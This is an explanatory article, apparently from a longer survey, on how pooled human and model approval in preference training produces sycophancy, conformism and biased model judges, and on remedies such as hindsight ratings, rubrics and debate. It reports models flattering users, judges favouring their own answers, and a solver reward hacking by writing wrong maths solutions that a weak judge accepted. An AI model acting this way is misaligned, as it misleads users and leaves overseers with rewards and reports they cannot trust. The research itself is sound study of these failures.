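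In both cases the company measured its own product. Percentage reductions are also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since an 80% reduction could take a model from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Absolute rates, like those in Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance, avoid this second problem. Companies usually change the data, the rewards and the model's instructions together, so a lower score on a new model doesn't show which change caused it. It also doesn't show whether the developers made the evaluators' preferences less biased or only outweighed them with other rewards.

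## Does approval by many evaluators, or by other models, produce conformism?

A chatbot that doesn't simply agree with whoever is talking could still give everyone the popular answer. For example, the physicians who blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid would have trained a model to give everyone that explanation. Whether pooled approval generally has this effect depends partly on how developers combine evaluators' verdicts and partly on what the evaluators have in common.

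### Fifty-one per cent against forty-nine

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns from people who want different things. In its example, a chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less. This slightly improves the replies for most users but badly harms those who can't afford college without the grant.

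Suppose 51% of raters mildly prefer reply A, which gives advice on application essays, and 49% badly need reply B, which explains the grant. Each rater in the first group values A one point more than B, and each rater in the second values B ten points more than A. On average, B is better by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1, or about 4.4 points. But each rater only chooses one reply, so A wins 51% of the comparisons and its reward is higher by ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04.

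The effect of that small lead depends on optimisation pressure, which can turn a nearly even split among raters into nearly uniform answers. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives A 51% of the time, which matches the raters. At $\beta = 50$, it gives A 88% of the time. Best-of-N with 16 replies would almost always return A.

With more than two replies, the result isn't simply the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. For $n$ replies, this is equivalent to ranking each reply $a$ by

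$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

which is its average chance of beating another reply. Suppose the developer adds reply C, a list of cheaper local colleges. The first group ranks the replies A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
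| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most raters still prefer A to B. The second group put A last, and the Borda count treats that low position as a rough sign of how little A helps them. But the outcome depends on which other replies are in the data, and raters can exploit this. If everyone in the first group falsely ranked C above B, the averages would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A would win.

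Pooling is less of a problem when raters' disagreement is just noise that affects every reply in the same way. The reward model then ranks replies by their average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Comparisons record which reply a person prefers, but not how much it benefits them. For example, someone who can't go to college without a grant and someone who is only faintly curious about the grant choose the same reply.

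### Changing how votes are combined

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, each reply has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ warns the developer that raters disagree or are using different standards. The developer can then investigate, or choose replies by a low point in their range so as to avoid those that some raters would strongly reject.

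One test of this used the hh-rlhf dataset, in which some raters compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. A model that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time. It was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which reply raters found more helpful (66.2% compared with 68.2%).

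On factual questions, this kind of caution could favour bland answers. If most physicians blamed acid for ulcers and a few blamed a bacterium, a vague reply that ulcers can have several causes might score best because neither side would strongly object. The method also can't use choices between A and B to measure how badly the second group needs the grant.

A developer could ask raters how strongly they feel. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

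Another remedy is to require approval from groups that usually disagree, for example by scoring each reply by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose 90% of the well-off students and 5% of the low-income students find A acceptable, while the figures for B are 70% and 95%. A then scores 5% and B scores 70%. The social network X uses a related rule for Community Notes, which it shows only when users who have tended to disagree with each other in the past rate them helpful.

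This protects minorities from a narrow majority, but the developer has to decide which divisions between people count. Either group can also veto a true answer, and both can easily approve a misconception they share. Coyne thinks weighting raters by group may be appropriate when the raters give evidence or exercise authority, but probably isn't when they only extend the designers' judgement.

The developer could also give the reward model information about the user. A low-income student would then read about the grant, and a well-off one would get help with essays. This works when users have different needs, but if the developer also supplied users' beliefs, each user would get the answer that people like them already accept, and the model would be sycophantic instead of conformist.

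### A taste for familiar text

Raters who disagree about what a response should say may still share a preference for familiar phrasing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They link it to psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed statements more likely to be true.

They model a reply's reward as its real usefulness plus a bonus for familiarity:

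$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ comes from a base model, which gives typical replies a higher probability. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward typicality for its own sake.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and finds that raters tended to consider the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of error of 0.07.

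Substituting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF gives, in the notation used here,

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a starting model produces five equally good jokes about coffee, one of them 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 5$, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the most common joke rises to 64% even if nobody thinks it is funnier than the rest. At $\beta = 20$ it rises to 97%.

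The measured bias may be too weak to produce such a large effect. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 50-token reply, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of about 0.011 on the total. At $\beta = 5$, this raises the exponent only from 1 to 1.06. Two equally correct replies can also differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for good writing.

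Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a model for several replies with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made the replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model could evidently still produce less typical replies after training.

### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies may converge on the same answers if they all learn from people with similar tastes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models, and they report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical.

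When one model answered the same request several times, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river.

Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired replies score between 0.1 and 0.2, but say this only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a fairer comparison is between replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original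 study, 61.2% of all pairs of replies to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling setting intended to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues still found that answers were highly concentrated. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers began collecting human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Their results therefore don't show whether the models are less varied than people.

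Schaeffer and colleagues also found that telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of variety. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

### Preference training or pretraining?

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining, later training or contaminated data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. They drew 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies varied in meaning compared with the base model's. OLMo 3's Think version reasons at length before it answers, while its Instruct version answers directly.

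| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety left, compared with the base model | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, imitation removed more variety than DPO. The Think version imitated only two teacher models, which may be why it lost so much at that stage. Versions trained only on automatic rewards kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they were much less accurate at following instructions and at grade-school maths.

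The DPO figures aren't a clean measure of human approval either, since most of OLMo 3's preference pairs didn't come from human raters. The teacher models may have learned from human approval, in which case imitating them would pass on some of its effects.

This study starts from the base model, so it can't measure how much pretraining had already narrowed the answers. But one result suggests that pretraining supplies some popular errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking its single most likely answer. This was also true of the base model, which had no preference training.

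Later training can also make a model repeat one answer when no answer is better than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to training on instructions. Together, these papers show that training after pretraining narrows what models say, but they attribute only part of the narrowing to preferences.

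### Models that judge models

A model judge can also favour its own answers and those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did on average, and judges favoured other answers from their own model family by about as much.

Hiding the models' names would not have solved this, because the bias fell slightly, by about 8%, when the researchers revealed which model wrote each answer. Removing the written scoring criteria didn't weaken it either. The judges seem to be responding to something in the answers themselves.

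A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it. A model that has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds will approve of that claim whichever model makes it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes counting self-preference only when a judge favours its own poor answer more than an equally poor one from another model. A developer could fix ignorance with a better-informed judge, but would need a judge from another model family to avoid favouritism. Even that may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured models that functioned similarly to them.

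Judges can also follow opinions that appear in the prompt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that in 2024 Koo and colleagues examined six biases in model judges, including the bandwagon effect, a tendency to follow the majority. A developer can check for this effect by adding a sentence saying that most people preferred one reply and seeing whether the verdict changes. Sharma and colleagues' feedback tests already showed assistants deferring to a single user's opinion.

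Adding more judges doesn't remove errors that they share, as Kohli's panel showed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a reply's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Length should affect a verbosity rating, but people apparently also consider whether the extra words are useful. A panel of models that all mistake length for verbosity will agree on the wrong ratings.

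Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies. They found that reward models and model judges matched the average rating less closely when the human ratings varied more, and also when the replies were of similar quality. Some of the drop for replies of similar quality is a statistical effect, since correlations usually weaken among items with similar scores. Still, if reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

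Replacing human raters with models should remove biases that come from a rater's own situation. A model judge doesn't get tired after an afternoon of reading about abuse, and it has no job to lose if it blames the solvent fumes. It also has no guilt about a quarrel with a sister, though it may still side with a user who describes one. But biases in the judge's training data are likely to remain. If a model was trained on ratings that favored familiar or lengthy replies, it will favor them in every comparison it makes, perhaps more consistently than the raters did.

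A developer can find out which has happened by asking people and models to judge the same pairs of replies, with the correct answers established separately. Models can help if only the people prefer a certain kind of error, but if both prefer it, using models saves money without correcting the error.

### Leaderboards and voters' tastes

Public leaderboards pool the approval of many strangers, who may all respond to the same features of style. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where visitors compare models in French. It reports that the style of an answer can sway votes, and that this effect is hard to separate from real preference when people can ask anything. Faster replies may also seem more fluent or reliable, whatever they contain.

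A leaderboard can try to subtract the effect of style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta\,(s_A - s_B)\big),$$

where $s$ measures a feature such as length and $\theta$ measures how much voters reward it. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, its replies are 200 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds of winning. Length then accounts for 0.30 of A's lead of 0.41, and with replies of equal length A would win only about 53% of the time. But longer replies are sometimes better, so the correction may remove some real quality. It also can't correct for flattery unless somebody measures flattery.

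A reward model trained on such votes could exaggerate voters' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) checks for this using pairs of replies that differ in a feature of style. It compares how strongly the feature predicts people's choices with how strongly it predicts the reward model's. If the feature predicts the reward model's choices much better, the reward model has probably turned a mild taste into a strong one.

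Developers have a commercial reason to cater to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversation, on LMArena. This version differed from the one Meta released to the public, so its high ranking was weak evidence of how good the public model was.

Testing several versions and keeping the highest-rated one can raise a score even if none of them is better. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high. Collecting new votes on the winner would remove that overestimate, but not an advantage gained by pleasing voters, because the new voters would probably have the same tastes.

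### When convergence is a good sign

Models that answer alike may all be right. Every good chatbot should say that viruses cause colds, and more varied answers would mean more errors. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate how much of the variety lost in training came from dropping wrong answers and how much from narrowing the range of correct ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss was among correct programs, so training mostly removed mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, the figure was 83%, so training mostly removed acceptable alternatives.

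For a metaphor or a joke, there is no correct answer to converge on, so convergence can't be a sign of truth. For a factual question, overall accuracy may not reveal conformism either. Suppose the popular answer is right on 90 questions out of 100. A model that always repeats the popular answer scores 90%, and so does a model that judges each question on the evidence and makes ten scattered mistakes. The two differ on the questions where most people are wrong:

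| | Popular answer is true | Popular answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist model | Gives the true answer | Gives the false answer |
| Model that follows the evidence | Usually gives the true answer | Usually gives the true answer |

Researchers could also vary the evidence and the reported majority separately. They might show a model a sound study that supports an unpopular answer about ulcers, then tell it that 90% of people reject that answer. A public poll is weak evidence on a medical question, so a model that accepted the study should hardly change its view. A poll of specialists who had read the study would be better evidence, and some deference to them would be reasonable. Agreement between models is likewise more informative when they learned from different sources and reached the answer in different ways.

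Questions that the public gets wrong and specialists get right are easy to find, but a model can answer them correctly by conforming to the specialists. Testing for conformism to specialists requires questions that only a minority of specialists answer correctly, and researchers usually learn which minority was right only after the other specialists have changed their minds. Researchers could, for example, train a model only on text from before 1980, give it the early evidence that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers, and check whether its answers still attribute ulcers to acid.

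## Designs that change who judges, what they see and when

Developers can't wait for specialists to change their minds before scoring an answer, but they can change the conditions under which an evaluator judges it and still use the verdict as the score.

Suppose a user plans to sell lunch boxes for $12 each. Ingredients and packaging cost $8 and delivery costs $5, so she would lose $1 on every box. She tells a chatbot that she is proud of the plan, has put $10,000 of savings into it and has stopped speaking to her brother because he called it reckless. One reply praises her courage, suggests an advertising campaign and tells her to avoid negative people. Another points out the loss and asks whether her brother might have been worried about her.

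### Raters who didn't write the prompt

If the user rates these replies herself, she is judging criticism of her own plan. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of the bias towards agreement may be self-agreement, where raters favour replies that match their own beliefs.

If self-agreement causes much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people who state a misconception usually believe it. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than ratings from other people would, but they don't test this.

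Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer the reply that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers that reply 30% of the time. If users who hold the misconception rate the replies to their own prompts, the agreeing reply wins 80% of comparisons and has a reward advantage of 1.39. If strangers rate them instead and 20% share the misconception, the agreeing reply wins only 40%, and the correcting reply has a reward advantage of 0.41. But if 70% of the strangers share the misconception, the agreeing reply still wins 65%. Separate raters therefore protect against errors peculiar to the user, but when an error is popular, they would only replace a sycophantic model with a conformist one.

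The closest thing to a test comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to score how far replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then compared how often people chose the more agreeable reply with how often people chose the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chose the more agreeable reply | Chose the less agreeable reply | Difference |
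|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd-workers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Much of this preference is harmless because it was often strong when the user was right. The difference was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For moral and interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

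The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, fits the conjecture. But the crowd-workers for hh-rlhf also wrote their own messages, and they showed little preference for unjustified moral support. The datasets also differ in their instructions, countries and mix of claims, so authorship may not explain the contrast. Nobody seems to have published a test in which authors and strangers rate the same replies.

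### Expert raters

An accountant would probably notice the $1 loss. Coyne argues that when raters give evidence about a difficult matter, developers should prioritize people with relevant expertise and may exclude everyone else.

Developers often check raters against answers the designers wrote. Coyne associates this check with raters who extend the designers' judgement. It makes little sense when the rater is an accountant hired for knowledge the designers lack. Checking whether several accountants agree is more useful, although it wouldn't reveal a mistake common to the profession, such as the physicians' mistake about ulcers.

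Little direct evidence shows that using expert raters makes models less sycophantic. Experts also have an advantage only in their own subject, so an accountant has no special insight into whether the user treated her brother fairly.

### Hiding the user's opinion

A developer can delete the user's remark about being proud before showing the exchange to an evaluator, who then has less reason to favour praise that echoes it. But a reply that begins "You're right to be proud" still reveals the user's opinion, and deleting the remark doesn't correct an evaluator who shares the user's mistake.

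Researchers can instead hide the opinion from the model that answers and see whether its judgement changes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses five neutral prompts to have a model judge an opinion or action, takes the majority verdict as the model's independent view, and compares that with what the model tells the user. If the model calls the lunch-box plan unprofitable when asked neutrally but promising when the plan's owner asks, the favourable answer is unlikely to come from ignorance of the arithmetic.

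This comparison detects only changes in the model's verdict, so a model that praises every business plan would pass. The user's opinion can also be relevant, since advice about whether to start a business should depend partly on what she wants.

Background information about a user can also make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. Leaving profiles out would avoid the increase, but the model might then give worse advice, for example because it didn't know how much money the user could afford to lose.

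Hiding who wrote an answer can reduce model judges' preference for their own work, provided the style is also disguised. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced some words in answers with synonyms. This changed judges' preferences more when they evaluated their own answers than when they compared other models' answers. In a check of 500 examples, people considered the original and altered versions equally good, so the judges had probably been responding to their own style.

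### Separate scores and written rubrics

An evaluator who gives a single verdict may let a warm tone outweigh a mistake in arithmetic. The developer can ask for separate scores for accuracy, tone and usefulness, then choose how much each counts. Suppose the praising reply scores 2, 9 and 3 out of 10, and the correcting reply scores 9, 6 and 8. If accuracy and usefulness have equal weight, the praising reply wins only when tone has more than two-thirds of the total weight.

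This works only if evaluators can tell the qualities apart. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, five people rated replies for both sycophancy and refusal to help. A model can help without flattering, but these raters treated refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing. With the refusal scale reversed, their two scores correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.23 to 0.41 for four model judges. The panel was small and knew the study's hypotheses, so its ratings may not be typical.

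A rubric divides the judgement further by listing the behaviours that an evaluator should score. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. To score sycophancy, a model judge compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The reward is a weighted sum,

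$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i s_i(x,y),$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Gaebler and colleagues initially chose the weights that best reproduced how three models ranked replies when told to follow the principles.

The principles discourage sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma 3 had ranked sycophantic replies higher even though it was supposed to be following the principles. This preference would have been hard to find in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it.

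They then made the weight increasingly negative, selected the highest-scoring replies and trained the models to imitate them. They measured the effect with Sharma and colleagues' biased-feedback test, asking each model for a numerical rating. The gap between the ratings for users who liked a text and users who disliked it fell substantially for all three models. It also fell for arguments, even though the training for this task used only poems and maths solutions.

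Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic reply a lower sycophancy score. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from a fixed set of replies, whereas a model that keeps generating new replies during training might produce some that please people in ways no criterion covers.

Judging criteria can themselves reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for desirable-sounding values likely to make a model judge favour agreement, then asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 of them, without mentioning sycophancy in the prompt. The rubric for supportiveness favoured replies to users that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

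The researchers trained a small Llama model on verdicts based on each rubric, and another version on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points.

These effects are modest and come from values chosen to produce them, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But a developer who adds "be supportive" to a rubric may be asking for flattery without realising it.

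### Critiques and debate

An evaluator who would miss the $1 loss can easily check it once someone points it out. A developer can therefore have a second model criticise each reply before the evaluator judges it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a more elaborate arrangement in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win.

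Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with such a consultant. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

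These results made debate look promising, but an adviser who has to defend a false answer is a weak baseline. In some experiments the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so the quotations may have helped the judge more than the argument did. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in 2024, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than they did alone.

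More recent experiments with people are fairly encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The arguments covered 10 scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

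Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't far above the 50% that people would get by guessing. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote after a debate did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Letting judges discuss their verdicts could make them conform. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels with more varied members.

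Debate had mixed results for model judges. It increased GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. Both models started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

A full debate may also be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it was correct, and a weaker model judged it. The consultant used for comparison defended its own solution instead of an assigned falsehood, which made the test fairer.

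Debate helped the judges classify solutions more accurately in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong ones, and had no effect in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

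These tests use finished models, but a critic could also help during training, when a model has time to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. If the judge accepted a solution in 6 of its 8 votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

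Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on an automatic check of the answer. The improvement in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy held up, because developers who have no correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

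The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, critiques became much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room for a complicated objection.

### Ratings after the consequences

The lunch-box seller may enjoy the praise on the day she receives it and regret it after her first month of sales. With hindsight feedback, she gives her rating after she has seen the result.

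Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain the difference between immediate and later ratings with two estimates of value:

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, and $U$ is the benefit the user can expect from acting on that state of mind. $b$ is the user's beliefs about the world, and $P$ is a separate prediction that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise the immediate value without improving the user's prospects, by making her more optimistic.

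Suppose the praising reply convinces the user that she has an 80% chance of making $20,000 and a 20% chance of losing her $10,000. She would value the plan at $14,000. If the real chance of success is 5%, the plan is worth −$8,500.

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of advice because waiting for real businesses to succeed or fail would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. In their main task, a chatbot helped shoppers choose among products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model played the shopper, simulated what happened after the purchase and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on judgments made before the simulated outcome and another on judgments made after it.

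They then tested Llama 3 models trained in these two ways on 200 people. Participants talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
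| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 if the participant bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The chatbots looked equally good on the immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to reject the one that misled people.

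On a separate test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667. Even this small improvement is interesting because the chatbots had learned only from shopping conversations, but it is much smaller than the improvement in shopping advice.

Shopping also suits this method unusually well, because the buyer can quickly find out whether a television has the promised resolution. Business advice is harder to judge by its results, since a business can fail through bad luck or survive a bad plan for years. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. If the simulating model's predictions about new businesses are too optimistic, training will also reward bad advice about them.

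Some consequences never become visible. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if the chatbot had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product, they could remain satisfied with its advice.

### The lunch-box plan and the brother

The designs can all help with the loss on each lunch box, but several do little about the quarrel.

| Design | The $1 loss | The quarrel with her brother |
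|---|---|---|
| Raters other than the user | They have no stake in the plan, but may miss the error | They have no pride to protect, but hear only her side |
| Expert raters | An accountant would probably notice it | No help from accounting expertise |
| Hiding her opinion | Praise gains less by echoing her pride | A neutral description of the quarrel may get a different verdict |
| Separate scores or a rubric | The error lowers the accuracy score, whatever the tone | Helps only if a criterion covers unwarranted support |
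| Critique or debate | The evaluator can check the critic's arithmetic | A critic can argue the brother's side, but the evaluator may have no way to check it |
| Hindsight feedback | The losses appear in her accounts | No help if the simulated outcome covers only the business |

In these forms, expert raters and hindsight feedback do not address social sycophancy, and neither does a critic who looks only for factual errors. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to subjects where answers cannot be checked automatically. In the main debate experiments, judges had to recognise correct answers, not unwarranted support.

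Having people other than the user rate the answer and describing the quarrel neutrally both address the problem more directly, because they keep her wish to be in the right from influencing the rating. Someone would still have to decide what fair treatment of her brother would have been. A family mediator could serve as the expert, and a simulation could include the brother's reaction, but the developer would have to realise that answering a question about a business plan also required a judgement about a family.

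## Designs that score against something other than approval

A developer can find the $1 loss on each lunch box without an accountant. A few lines of code can subtract the costs from the price and give no points to a reply that promises a profit on every box. Neither the user's pride nor an evaluator's taste affects the score. But the developer can't use this code to judge the user's quarrel with her brother.

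### Tests, proof checkers and known answers

To train a model with verifiable rewards, a developer has it attempt a problem many times and runs a program that scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes passing attempts more likely. On a maths problem, the program compares the final number with a known answer. On a coding task, it runs unit tests, and on a formal proof, it runs a proof checker such as Lean, which confirms that every step follows from the ones before it.

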